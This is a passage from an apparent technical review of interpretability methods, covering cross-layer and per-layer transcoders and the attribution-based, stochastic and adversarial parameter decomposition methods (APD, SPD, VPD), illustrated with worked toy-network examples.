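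The CLT may also have missed the feature for an ordinary reason, such as a lack of space in its dictionary. When a reader raised this, Lange replied that the loss encourages CLTs to miss middle-layer features. That makes such gaps more likely, but it doesn't show what caused this one. Lange also mentioned that CLTs do badly on memorised sequences, which the team could not explain, even though a lookup table ought to handle those best, so a licence is a poor example to generalise from.

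Lange and colleagues concede that the CLT could be right and that the intermediate structure could be an artifact of the PLT. Their abstract describes the evidence from language models as "preliminary".

### Per-layer transcoders can be wrong too

Even with only one layer to explain, a transcoder can learn a mechanism that the network doesn't have. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input:

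yₙ = ReLU(xₙ) + ReLU(−xₙ)

On random, mostly zero inputs, a transcoder with a tanh penalty recovers these two ReLUs for each coordinate almost exactly. Olah then made one particular input,

p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, …)

appear again and again in the training data. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature that detects p and writes all three 1s at once. The ordinary features for those coordinates shifted so that they were no longer active on p. The original layer has no special treatment of p, so the transcoder had memorised something that the network had not.

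The incentive is the same as in the Boolean network. Three separate features on p would write three vectors of length 1, for a total length of 3, while the memorising feature writes one vector of length √3, or about 1.73. Olah found that memorisation requires both repetition and sparsity pressure, and that how much occurs depends on their product.

The memorising feature gives the right output on p but computes it differently from the real layer, as a small change to the input shows. One version writes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which is 1 on p, to each of the three coordinates. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, this feature raises all three outputs by 0.1, whereas the real layer raises only the first.

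Olah calls the note very preliminary and compares it to results a colleague might share at a lab meeting. He thinks the errors of per-layer transcoders are somewhat limited, because each transcoder has to predict the correct residual stream after a single nonlinear step. As an analogy, he suggests that two sorting algorithms with the same memory contents after every step are probably the same algorithm. CLTs don't have this protection, and in the Boolean network the CLT produces the correct output at both layers but computes the second layer's output from the residual stream before the first layer.

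In real models, many per-layer features also fail to match the mechanism. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder both align closely with a single neuron of the original MLP. In late layers, these account for around half of all feature activity or more. The paper also compared the transcoders' and MLPs' Jacobians, which describe how a small change in each input affects each output. The agreement between them came mainly from the neuron features. The other features matched the MLP's Jacobian poorly, varied more between training runs and stayed closer to their random starting values.

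The remaining features may still be genuine, since a genuine feature could be spread over many neurons, and the same transcoders were much better than neurons at detecting particular two-word phrases. But a PLT feature missing from a CLT needs independent evidence before it counts as a step the CLT skipped. For the two present-tense features in Gemma, one could begin by checking whether either aligns with a neuron or reappears in a newly trained transcoder.

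Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested a per-layer transcoder against a language model with known units. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, only eight of which can be active on a token, so each MLP output is a sum of eight known vectors. They then gave a transcoder as many features as an MLP has neurons, with the same number active on each token.

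The transcoder's reconstruction error was only 1%, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest feature was 0.709, or an angle of about 45 degrees. An SAE with the same settings reached 0.465. The average could combine many near-perfect matches with many complete misses. Either way, the transcoder failed to recover much of the true structure, despite its almost perfect reconstruction and conditions that favoured it. Since the model's neurons are known at every layer, training a CLT on it would be a good test of whether CLTs skip steps on real text.

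### Comparing a CLT with an earlier analysis

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studies how GPT-2 small completes "from the year 1711 to 17". This is a different kind of check because Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already traced the behaviour to particular MLP neurons, which suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire's CLT had 49,152 features per layer, with an average of 79 active at a time. When the CLT replaced the MLPs, the model predicted the same token as the original 59% of the time.

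For each influential feature, Goodfire added up its decoder vectors over all later layers and measured how the sum affected every possible final year. The feature with the strongest effect on "18" promoted years above 12, especially those above 60, but its effect hardly depended on the starting year. The neurons in the earlier analysis varied much more with the starting year.

Another feature, ranked 14th of 137, promoted small numbers and so pushed in the wrong direction. Goodfire notes that some narrow features, such as one that contributed only when the starting year was 11, look more like entries in a lookup table than the original neurons do.

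The features' narrowness fits the concern about lookup tables, but the features aren't where depth collapse would put them. Goodfire says its greater-than features are often in later layers. The feature numbers seem to run consecutively through the network, whose layers are numbered 0 to 11. If so, all nine features Goodfire describes are in layers 7 to 9.

Attention probably explains this. Features at the final position, where the current token is "17", can respond to the starting year only after attention has moved it there from an earlier position. This leaves little opportunity to move the comparison into the first layers. It also makes the replication a weak test of depth collapse in general, since the theory predicts skipping mainly where an early layer already has all the necessary information.

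Some of the difference from the earlier analysis may arise because Goodfire chose features using a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined many. A feature's effect in isolation often did not match the texts on which it was most active. Goodfire suggests that interactions with other features may explain this, and cautions that a method designed for neurons may not suit features that write to several layers.

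### Changing the penalty

Lange and colleagues think summing decoder lengths is the most promising change to try first, because it removes the discount for writing to many layers, but they had not trained a CLT this way. A commenter who had tried it while training CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers. Summing the lengths also made them vary more and made the constant inside the tanh harder to set.

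The tanh may explain much of this result. For a strongly active feature, the tanh is close to its maximum, so a second decoder of equal length raises the penalty by about 4% with summed lengths, compared with 3% with the concatenated length. The difference is larger for weak features, where the increase can be 92% with summed lengths and 40% with the concatenated length.

Applying the tanh to each layer separately and adding the results would penalize two equal decoders twice as much as one. But this would also discourage features that several layers compute together. And as the Boolean example shows, a penalty that is the same for one feature with two decoders as for two features with one decoder each does not favor the real circuit over the shortcut.

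Another proposal is to penalise large differences in activity between layers. Lange and colleagues note that this could force a CLT to learn spurious features for a layer that does very little. The penalty also would not fix the underlying problem, because a CLT could satisfy it with late features unrelated to the missing steps.

### Limiting how far a feature can write

Another option is to let each feature write only to its own layer and the next few. Training would also take much less compute. In an 80-layer model, a full CLT has 3,240 decoder matrices, but it would have only about 390 if each feature could write to at most five layers.

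Lange and colleagues expect such a limit to prevent many of the worst cases, in which a feature jumps over a long stretch of the network, but they don't claim that it removes the incentive to skip steps. In the Boolean network, the two steps are in neighbouring layers, so a CLT could skip the second even if its features wrote to only two layers. Features could also pass a signal from one window to the next. A feature that the network actually maintains over twenty layers would again appear several times in the graph, which is the duplication that CLTs were meant to remove.

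### Rewarding the right internal steps

A more direct approach is to include the network's internal steps in the loss. Lange and colleagues suggest rewarding features whose activations follow those of real neurons at each layer. But a neuron may take part in many features, so matching neurons too closely could bring back the problem that dictionaries were supposed to solve. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* offers some encouraging evidence from per-layer transcoders, reporting that extra training terms can turn their features into combinations of a few neurons with little loss of reconstruction quality.

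Olah's suggestion is to penalise the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. Computing both in full would be very expensive, so he compares their effects on random vectors v:

penalty = average of ‖J_MLP·v − J_transcoder·v‖²

In the absolute-value example, matching the Jacobian removed the memorising feature, though the ordinary features for the three coordinates remained slightly distorted. Olah warns that a transcoder could exploit barely active features with very large weights, which affect the Jacobian but add little to the sparsity penalty. He also doubts that an exact match is desirable in a real model, because neurons that contribute to several features have small effects on the Jacobian that a good dictionary should leave out.

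Jacobian matching, applied to a CLT one layer at a time, would detect the shortcut in the Boolean network. When the expression is true, raising e by a small amount raises i by the same amount, but in the CLT i doesn't depend on e. It would also penalize legitimate sharing. If two layers independently read x and write to y, a single CLT feature that reads x at the first layer doesn't depend on what the second layer reads, so the penalty would count it as an error.

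One way around this would be a penalty that compares only how a later MLP and its CLT reconstruction respond to what earlier MLPs have written. The penalty would be zero in the parallel network, where neither the second layer nor its reconstruction responds to the first layer's output. It would be positive in the Boolean network, where only the second layer responds. It would also be positive for amplification, and the CLT would have to list an amplified feature again at each layer that strengthens it. Those repeated features would make the graph longer, but they would correspond to steps the network takes.

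## Weight bundles that span layers: attribution-based parameter decomposition

Crosscoders and transcoders learn features from a network's activations, and researchers then have to check whether the network's weights really work that way. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), which instead splits all of a trained network's weights into bundles called *parameter components*. Ideally, each bundle holds all the weights the network needs for one job, whichever layers they are in.

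### Bundles as long as the whole network

Write out every weight in every layer as one long vector θ. A parameter component is another vector of the same length. Most of its entries may be zero, and the others can be in one layer or in all of them. The components have to satisfy the weight-sum condition:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Braun and colleagues call this faithfulness. Bushnaq and colleagues, in their later work on a small language model, use the clearer term "parameter-faithful".

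In a network with one weight in each of two layers and θ = (3, 2), the components (3, 0.5) and (0, 1.5) sum to θ, and so do (4, 0) and (−1, 2). A component can therefore contain part of a weight, or more than the whole weight if another component offsets the excess.

Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. They argue that a single vector of weights still implements this fact. Changing the weights along that vector should change the output on inputs that need the fact, while removing the vector should make no difference on any other input.

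Decomposing weights prevents the shortcut by which a CLT can skip a step, because a parameter component has only the original network's connections. For example, its weights at layer 5 read the residual stream at layer 5, after the earlier layers have written to it.

The weight-sum condition also limits how finely APD can divide a simple operation. If a layer applies a single linear map, a transcoder can split that map into ever narrower features as its dictionary grows. Braun and colleagues expect APD to find one component for the whole map, however many components it is allowed, because specialised versions of the map would not add up to the original weights.

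On its own, however, the condition permits components unrelated to how the network works. Suppose someone trains 99 other networks of the same shape, each for one of the original network's tasks, and defines a hundredth component as θ minus the sum of the other 99. The hundred components add up to θ, and on every task a single one of them gives the right output. Braun and colleagues describe a case of this kind and exclude it by counting components as unused only if removing any combination of them, partly or fully, leaves the output the same. In the example, removing half of the hundredth component would leave weights that are unlikely to perform any of the tasks.

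There are far too many combinations to check, so APD does not enforce this definition directly. It estimates which components an input uses and tests only the combination that removes all the unused ones.

### One training step

The components start out random. Each training step takes a batch of inputs and runs the original network on them. A backward pass then gives the gradient of every output with respect to every weight. Multiplying a weight's gradient by a component's share of that weight gives an estimate of how much the output would change without that share. APD combines these products into an attribution score for component n on input x:

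Aₙ(x) = √[ (1/d) · Σₒ ( Σₗᵢⱼ (∂fₒ/∂θₗᵢⱼ) · Pₙₗᵢⱼ )² ]

Here fₒ is one of the network's d outputs, l is the weight matrix, and i and j are the row and column of a weight in it.

APD then selects the components with the highest scores. It uses batch top-k, the selection method of the BatchTopK dictionaries, so k is the average number of components selected per input. With a batch of 2,048 inputs and k = 1.28, it selects the 2,621 highest scores in the whole batch. The indicator sₙ(x) is 1 if APD selects component n for input x, and 0 if it doesn't.

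The network then runs a second time, with only the selected components as its weights. The *minimality loss* measures how far the new output is from the original one:

L_min = D( f(x; θ), f(x; Σₙ sₙ(x)·Pₙ) )

where D is a measure of distance such as the squared error. Training changes the selected components to reduce this loss, which should also raise their scores on similar inputs in later steps.

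The *simplicity loss* keeps APD from putting the entire network into one component. It is based on the rank of a matrix, the number of independent directions that the matrix can write. A rank-one matrix reads one direction and writes one direction. Since rank is a whole number and provides no useful gradient, APD uses the matrix's singular values λ, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions:

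L_simple = Σₙ sₙ(x) · Σₗ Σₘ (λₙₗₘ)ᵖ

The sum covers every singular value m of every matrix l in each selected component, and p is at most 1. As p approaches 0, each nonzero term approaches 1, so the sum approaches the total rank of these matrices.

The last part of the loss enforces the weight-sum condition:

L_sum = Σₗᵢⱼ (θₗᵢⱼ − Σₙ Pₙₗᵢⱼ)²

The total loss is L_sum + β·L_min + α·L_simple, where β and α set the relative weights of the terms. A second backward pass adjusts the components to reduce this loss. Braun and colleagues do not decompose the network's biases, the constants added to each neuron's input, but treat them as one component that is always active.

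### When a component helps in one layer and hurts in another

The attribution formula sums the products of gradient and weight over all layers before squaring, so contributions from different layers can cancel.

Suppose a network has one output, and a component has weights in layers 2 and 6. By the gradient estimate, the weights in layer 2 raise the output by 0.9, and those in layer 6 lower it by 0.7. The component's score is |0.9 − 0.7| = 0.2. If enough other components score 0.5, APD won't select this one, although the weights in either layer alone would have outscored them. If APD instead took the square root of the sum of the squared contributions, the score would be √(0.81 + 0.49) ≈ 1.14.

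Cancellation is less likely in a network with many outputs, because the effects have to cancel at every output. If the same component also contributed 0.9 and 0.7 to a second output, its effects there would add up to 1.6, and its score would be √((0.2² + 1.6²)/2), again about 1.14.

Leaving out a component whose effects cancel can be correct. In the parallel network that detects when exactly one of two conditions holds, layer 1 adds 2 to the answer when both hold, and layer 2 subtracts 2. If we consider only the weights with which the two neurons write to the stream, a component that holds both weights has a score of 1 when only one condition holds and 0 when both do. Removing it when both hold leaves the answer at 0, which is correct. If each layer's weight were a separate component, APD would need both components when both conditions hold.

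One could reasonably say that the "exactly one" mechanism is inactive when both conditions hold, and the bundle describes that mechanism well. But both layers are working on that input, so this description would mislead someone who wanted to know which layers were. The stricter definition of an unused component doesn't help, because it lets an experimenter remove any fraction of a component but not one layer's part alone.

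In the case of 0.9 and −0.7, the second run of the network measures how much the omission actually changes the output. If the estimates are accurate and nothing else changes, the output will be off by 0.2 and the squared error will be 0.04. The minimality loss does not include the much larger changes within the two layers. This loss also trains only the selected components, because the omitted one took no part in the run. Training may change the selected components so that they supply the missing 0.2, and the weight-sum condition then requires an equal and opposite change elsewhere. This could mix one mechanism's weights into another's component.

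Braun and colleagues partly address this with an additional loss, which they use in their experiments on networks with MLP layers. It compares the neurons' activations in the two runs, so the selected components have to reproduce the intermediate steps as well as the output. If the omitted component contained the input weights of neurons in layers 2 and 6, this loss would reflect the change in both layers. The loss can also be too strict. According to theories of computation in superposition, unused components add noise to a neuron's input that the nonlinearity then filters out, and a good decomposition should not have to reproduce that noise. Braun and colleagues consider the choice of which activations to match an open problem.

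### Small changes and large removals

The gradient describes the effect of a very small change to the weights, but removing a component can be a large change, so a gradient-based estimate of the effect of removal can be far off. Suppose a component supplies an attention head's entire score of 10 for one position, and the only other position has a score of 0. The first position gets 99.995% of the attention. Slightly reducing its score makes almost no difference, so the gradient estimate for removing the component is a drop of about 0.05 percentage points. Actually removing it makes the scores equal and lowers the first position's share to 50%.

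Gradients can also overestimate an effect, by an amount that depends on how the component's layers are connected. If two weights in series, both equal to 1, multiply an input of 1, removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. The gradient estimate is 2, because it counts the full effect once for each weight. With three such weights, it would be 3. If two weights of 0.5 instead multiply the same input in parallel and their results are added, the estimate is 1, which is correct. APD may therefore give a higher score to a component that carries out several steps in sequence than to one whose layers work in parallel, even if removing either would have the same effect.

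The second run doesn't have this problem, because it removes the unselected components. If APD wrongly leaves out the component that controls the attention head, the output changes and the minimality loss rises. The step then trains the other components to work without the missing one, instead of going back to select it.

### Why parts used together end up together

Only a limited number of components can be selected, and each counts as one however many layers it covers. Two pieces of weight that the network always uses together therefore count as two components if they are separate but only one if they are joined. Joining them doesn't change the simplicity loss, which adds up the singular values of both pieces either way. Joining pieces that the network sometimes uses separately has a drawback: when an input needs only one of them, the selected component also includes weights that the input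 doesn't need.

Braun and colleagues derive this trade-off from the length of a description. Suppose someone wants to record which components the network used on each input, and how strongly. Naming one of C components takes log₂(C) bits. If it takes α bits to record the strength of each rank-one piece, the cost per input is

Σ over used components of [ log₂(C) + α · (total rank over all layers) ]

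With 256 components, a name takes 8 bits. Let α also be 8, and consider two rank-one pieces in different layers. The table gives the total number of bits over 100 inputs in two cases:

| | Together on 60 inputs, one alone on 20 | Together on 30 inputs, one alone on 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Two components | 2,240 | 1,760 |
| One joined component | 1,920 | 1,920 |

Joining two pieces into one component saves log₂(C) bits whenever the network uses both and wastes α bits whenever it uses only one. A higher α therefore gives smaller components. At α = 0, the best description has a single component containing the whole network, and at very high α, every component has rank one.

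In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked why it should take 2α bits to record the strength of a joined component when APD computes only one score for it. Without the extra α, joining pieces would never make the description longer, so there would be no argument for keeping them apart. A member of the team replied that they wanted to record each rank-one piece separately, but agreed that this part of the argument was unsatisfying. The penalty on rank may still be a sensible choice, but its derivation is incomplete.

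Grouping weights by when the network uses them can also put two mechanisms into one component. Filan (2025), in *41*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, asked Lee Sharkey, one of APD's developers, whether the method would treat a car's steering wheel and speedometer as one part, since both are in use whenever the car is moving. Sharkey answered that it depends on which function of the car one wants to explain. If the function is to get from one place to another and the driver ignores the speedometer, removing the speedometer changes nothing. He agreed that the inputs have to include cases in which one mechanism is used without the other, or APD may merge them.

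If the network uses two steps of a circuit on the same inputs, APD has a reason to put them into one component, just as it would with two layers that build one feature in parallel. This is less of a problem than when a crosscoder merges two features, because the component still contains the network's weights, and a researcher can use them to check whether the later layer reads what the earlier one writes.

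### The penalty for spreading over layers

The simplicity loss adds up the ranks of a component's matrices, which puts components that span several layers at a disadvantage. Suppose one network computes ReLU(x) with a single neuron whose input and output weights are both 1. A second network divides the same job between two layers, each with one neuron whose weights are both √½, or about 0.71. Each layer of the second network contributes half of ReLU(x), so the two networks compute the same function. The penalties for a component that contains the whole job are:

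| Penalty | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 2 | 4 |
| Singular values, p = 0.9 | 2 | 2.93 |
| Singular values, p = 1 | 2 | 2.83 |

Braun and colleagues used values of p between 0.9 and 1, so in practice the penalty for splitting a job between two layers is less than half of what the rank would suggest. They acknowledge that a simplicity measure should be the same for both networks, and that APD may have more trouble finding components that span many layers. They mention a possible replacement from statistical learning theory that doesn't refer to layers, but call it speculative.

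Splitting the component by layer would not avoid the penalty, because the two halves have the same total rank as the whole and would take up two places instead of one. The penalty matters more when shifting weights between components can leave a job with fewer matrices than the network actually uses for it.

### Features in superposition

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks for which they believed they knew the right answer. The simplest has a single weight matrix W, which compresses its inputs into a smaller number of dimensions and then reconstructs them:

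x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀ·W·x + b)

One version has 5 inputs and 2 dimensions, and the other has 40 inputs and 10 dimensions. Each input is zero 95% of the time and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. Because few inputs are active at once, the network can store them in superposition.

Column j of W is the direction that stores input j, and the network needs it only when that input is active. Each expected component is therefore a matrix with one column of W and zeros everywhere else. Standard matrix factorisations can't produce these components, because they find at most as many components as the rank of W, which is 2 or 10.

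APD found components whose columns pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 in the small network and 0.996 in the larger one, but the columns were only 89% and 94% of the correct length. Since the components still add up to W, the missing part of each column must be in other components. The team suspects that each component picked up small amounts of other mechanisms while learning to reproduce interference in the network's output.

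Training was brittle in the small network, and to get these results the team had to calculate the attributions from the sum of the components instead of from the original network. This change didn't help elsewhere. In the larger network, they set k to 1, although two inputs are active on average.

### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

The next network has 100 inputs and has to compute, for each of them,

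yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

The network computes 100 functions with one MLP layer of 50 neurons, so it can't use a separate neuron for each function. Each input is active 1% of the time, with a random value between −1 and 1. The network first maps each input to a fixed random direction in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. Braun and colleagues hoped to find one component for each function. They started with 130 components because some stop being active during training.

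The researchers measured each neuron's role in a function by multiplying how strongly input i affects the neuron by how strongly the neuron affects output i. For each input, they found a component that used roughly the same neurons as the original network used for that input. They then removed half of the components at random. The output usually changed little if they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply if they removed those too.

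The separation wasn't complete. Some components also held part of the computation for a second input, so removing them hurt performance on inputs where they should not have mattered. The choice of k affected the kind of error. One input is active at a time on average, but the team chose k = 1.28 so that a batch would almost never have more active inputs than places for active components. Most batches then had places left over, and APD spread some functions over several components. With k = 1, fewer functions were split, but more components performed two functions in full.

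A later analysis, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025), questions whether this network does what its designers thought. The random directions overlap slightly, so the residual stream mixes a little of every input into every output. The MLP has to correct for this mixing as well as compute the ReLU functions. When the researchers removed the mixing, the trained network no longer did better than one that computes 50 of the functions properly and ignores the other 50. Its advantage grew almost in proportion to the amount of mixing, as long as there wasn't too much.

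They also trained a network with the mixing and then switched it to the task without the mixing. Its error immediately rose to or above that of the simple solution. Most of what its neurons read and wrote lay in directions determined by the mixing, though they could not fully explain how the network worked.

This weakens the experiment as a test of APD. The designers assumed that the trained network's true mechanisms were 100 separate functions, but the network also seems to have learned a correction shared by all the inputs. A decomposition could match the designers' expectations and still miss that correction. Even so, the components match the neurons that the network uses for each input, and removing unrelated components does little harm.

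### Functions spread over two layers

To test components that span layers, Braun and colleagues used a similar network with two MLP layers of 25 neurons each, and kept the task and inputs the same. They started with 200 components and expected about half to become inactive.

APD found components with weights in both layers, and most of them corresponded to one of the 100 functions. Removing half of the components had similar effects to those in the one-layer network. But the results were less clean than in that network, and more components performed two functions. When the team restricted each component to rank one in every layer, a component could no longer perform two functions in full, and almost no functions were split between components. This restriction works well here because each function needs only one direction per layer. It would be wrong for a mechanism that needs more, and APD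 was developed partly to find such mechanisms.

The task can be done in a single step, and the two layers only need to split the computation, so it tests whether APD can find cross-layer superposition but not whether it can recover a multi-step circuit. The comparison of neurons would miss any effect a layer 1 neuron has by changing the input of a layer 2 neuron, because it multiplies what each neuron reads directly from the input by what it writes directly to the output. The network also uses the same kind of random directions as the one-layer version, so the doubts about mixing probably apply to it too.

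For their other cross-layer test, Braun and colleagues set the weights by hand, which avoids any uncertainty about the right answer. The network receives a number x between 0 and 5 and four switches, each of which is on 5% of the time. A switch turns on one of four functions of the form

F(x) = a·cos(b·x + c) + d·sin(e·x + f) + g

and the network adds up the functions that are on. Ten neurons approximate each function, and the team placed them at random, usually in both layers. No neuron serves two functions, so the correct decomposition assigns every weight to exactly one of four components.

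APD's four components reproduced the outputs almost perfectly, and each mostly contained the weights of one function. But some contained weights that don't exist in the network. One component's second-layer output weights and another's first-layer output weights had ended up in other components. Braun and colleagues say this may be because APD is hard to train on hand-made networks, or because the simplicity loss penalises a component for having weights in an additional layer.

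The team describes this result as cherry-picked from many runs, and small changes in the settings led to very different results. It is still the most informative of the tests for credit across layers, because the right layer for every weight is known. The outputs were almost perfect even though APD had assigned some layers' weights to the wrong component, so good outputs do not prove that the credit is right.

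Nobody has shown APD recovering a computation in which one layer produces an intermediate result that another layer depends on. The hand-set Boolean network of Lange and colleagues, which computes two XORs and then combines them, would be a suitable test. APD's developers said in the online discussion that they had considered Boolean circuits but chose other networks, and that they would welcome such experiments.

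### Memory, settings and the choice of k

Every component is as large as the original network, so decomposing a network with 100 million weights into 10,000 components would require storing a trillion numbers, and training would require more. Braun and colleagues reply that the useful components are probably simple enough to store in a compressed form, and that training sparse dictionaries for every layer and working out their connections could require even more resources. In the online discussion, they proposed splitting the network into rank-one pieces first and then grouping them.

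APD is also sensitive to some of its settings, mainly the weights of the losses and, to a lesser extent, k. The learning rate, the batch size and p made little difference. Braun and colleagues had fewer such problems in larger toy networks and hoped that the sensitivity might come from the strong interference in small ones. Later tests have weakened that hope. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, three members of the team (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) tried APD on a deeper version of the cross-layer network and on a superposition network with an extra matrix, and found both unmanageably difficult to decompose correctly.

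Readers disagreed about how much the gradient estimates matter. One said that in their experience, gradients give almost the same attributions as removing each component. The developers had tried removing components one at a time in earlier versions, mostly on the hand-made network, and noticed little difference. But they expected gradients to work less well for attention heads that strongly favour one position. None of their test networks contains attention, so their results don't show whether the two methods would agree in transformers.

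They planned to replace the gradients with masks, learned during training, that determine which components are active on each input. A reader worried that such masks could find mechanisms the network doesn't have. One of the developers answered that the stricter definition of an unused component should prevent this. Under that definition, the output must stay the same even when components are only partly removed, and a mask can't do useful computation under that constraint. This is a good argument if training tests partial removal, which APD does not.

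The hardest setting to choose in a real network would be k. Sharkey told Filan that the team had searched for values of k that recovered the known mechanisms of their toy networks. A researcher who doesn't know the mechanisms can't do that, and the compressed-computation experiment shows that a small change in k can determine whether APD splits functions or joins them. The methods that followed APD drop the fixed k and begin with small pieces of single weight matrices.

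## Single-layer weight pieces and how they are grouped across layers

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in June 2025, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called *subcomponents*. APD's components can span the whole network from the start, but with SPD, researchers have to assemble multi-layer components from subcomponents after training.

If v is the direction that a subcomponent reads and u is the direction that it writes, a weight matrix W becomes

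W ≈ u₁·v₁ᵀ + u₂·v₂ᵀ + … + u_C·v_Cᵀ

The number of subcomponents, C, can be larger than the rank of W, which lets SPD find mechanisms in superposition. Each subcomponent also takes little memory. A 768 by 3,072 weight matrix has about 2.4 million numbers, but storing each of its subcomponents takes only 3,840.

### Predicting which pieces an input needs

APD uses gradient estimates to select a fixed average number of components per input. SPD instead trains a tiny MLP for each subcomponent to predict its *causal importance* g on each input. An importance of 0 means that removing any fraction of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged, and 1 means that the whole subcomponent is needed on that input. Each MLP receives only the strength of the signal that its subcomponent reads.

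Training tests these predictions by scaling the subcomponents down at random. Each one gets a mask

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. With g = 0.25 and r = 0.4, the mask is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55, so 55% of the subcomponent remains. With g = 1, the mask is always 1. The network then runs with every subcomponent multiplied by its mask, and training compares the output with the original. The full loss is

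loss = L_sum + β₁·L_random + β₂·L_layer + β₃·Σ gᵖ

L_sum enforces the weight-sum condition. L_random is the output error with random masks on all the matrices at once, and L_layer is the same error with random masks on one matrix at a time. The last term, with p above 0, penalizes importance. Without it, SPD could give every subcomponent an importance of 1 on every input and never remove anything.

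Because a random mask is almost never exactly zero, training can correct a subcomponent even on inputs where its predicted importance is zero, which APD can't do. SPD's penalty also doesn't depend on the size of the weights, so it doesn't shrink them. On the two small superposition networks, SPD's subcomponents averaged 99% and 101% of the correct length, with almost none of the shrinkage seen with APD.

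### Parts that cancel across two layers

Random masks can reveal work that disappears when two layers' contributions cancel. In the parallel network that detects when exactly one of two conditions holds, layer 1 adds 2 to the answer when both hold, and layer 2 subtracts 2. Suppose that the weights with which each layer writes to the answer form one subcomponent. These are the results of removing different amounts when both conditions hold:

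| What remains | Answer | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Both subcomponents | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1's only | 2 | 4 |
| Half of layer 1's, all of layer 2's | −1 | 1 |
| Random fractions of both | 0 on average | 0.67 on average |

A test that removed both together would show that neither matters. Random masks usually leave more of one than of the other, which produces an error that SPD can eliminate by giving both subcomponents an importance of 1. SPD therefore credits both layers on this input, whereas an APD component containing both pieces has a score of zero.

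Backup components cause a different problem. Suppose a component in layer 9 takes over completely whenever one in layer 5 is missing. The output is correct if either remains, so SPD needs to mark only one as important, and its loss is the same for either choice. SPD could therefore credit the backup for work that the layer-5 component does on a normal run. Bushnaq and colleagues note more generally that self-repair can let a network produce the right output without a causally important subcomponent.

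### A separate charge for every layer

A mechanism spread over three layers needs at least one subcomponent in each, and the loss penalizes each subcomponent separately. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this favours mechanisms within a single layer. Splitting one ReLU equally between two layers, as in the earlier example, raises APD's penalty from 2 to about 2.9. SPD's penalty rises from 2 to 4 if all the subcomponents have an importance of 1, because halving a subcomponent's effect doesn't halve its penalty.

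SPD can't move the computation to an earlier layer as a CLT might, but it can give less credit to each layer. Suppose several layers each have one subcomponent, and their equal contributions add up to 1 in the output. Take the squared error under random masks plus 0.05 times the sum of the importances (p = 1). The importances that minimise this loss are:

| Layers sharing the work | Contribution of each | Importance of each |
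|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.0625 | 0 |

The total contribution is the same in every row, but once sixteen layers share it, the optimal description gives none of them credit. A smaller penalty would raise the number of layers at which this happens. Real subcomponents have uneven effects, so the weakest contributions would probably lose their credit first.

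### What SPD found in toy networks

SPD recovered the expected mechanisms in all the toy networks on which its developers had tested APD, and in some that APD could not handle. One of these is a superposition network that stores five inputs in two dimensions, with an added identity matrix in the middle that is needed for every input. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for each matrix, but it found just one for each of the five inputs and two that together made up the identity matrix.

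The cross-layer tests used the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons across two layers, and a similar network that computes 102 functions with 51 neurons across three layers. For each function, SPD found subcomponents in the input matrices of all the layers, and these used nearly the same neurons as the original network. The results depended on the random starting values. In the two-layer network, the neurons' contributions were also slightly too large, which the team could not explain.

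APD split the output matrix of the one-layer network into roughly one component per function, but SPD found 50 subcomponents that were all active together on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these as a single component of rank 50, and think APD's answer was wrong because of a poor choice of k. In the two- and three-layer networks, they likewise treat all the output matrices as one component that spans the layers.

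The researchers grouped the subcomponents by hand, using what they knew about the tasks. This is reasonable for the 100 functions, because each group responds to one input. The evidence for one large output component is weaker, because its subcomponents are always active, and two unrelated matrices that every input needs would also always be active.

### Choosing masks that do the most damage

Random masks become a weak test when there are many subcomponents, because the subcomponents' effects tend to cancel out. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant subcomponents affect the output by 0.1 each, half raising it and half lowering it. With random masks, the output typically changes by about 0.3. Removing only the 50 that raise the output lowers it by 5, but random masks almost never come close to that combination.

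*Adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in May 2026, searches for such combinations. It keeps the mask formula but adjusts the numbers r by gradient ascent to make the error as large as possible. Training then changes the subcomponents and their importances to reduce that error. The mask can remove any fraction of a subcomponent with an importance of 0, but it leaves a subcomponent with an importance of 1 intact.

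VPD uses both random and adversarial masks, and adds a penalty on how often each subcomponent is important. For each use, it charges

gᵖ · log₂(1 + total of gᵖ over the batch)

One subcomponent that is fully important on 200 tokens receives a penalty of about 1,530, while two that are fully important on 100 tokens each receive about 1,332 together. This encourages VPD to separate unrelated jobs that could share one rank-one piece. The team had noticed subcomponents that seemed to do one job when their input signal was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

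VPD also puts any difference between a matrix and the sum of its subcomponents into a leftover piece. This piece always has zero importance, so the masks can remove it freely, and another loss keeps it small.

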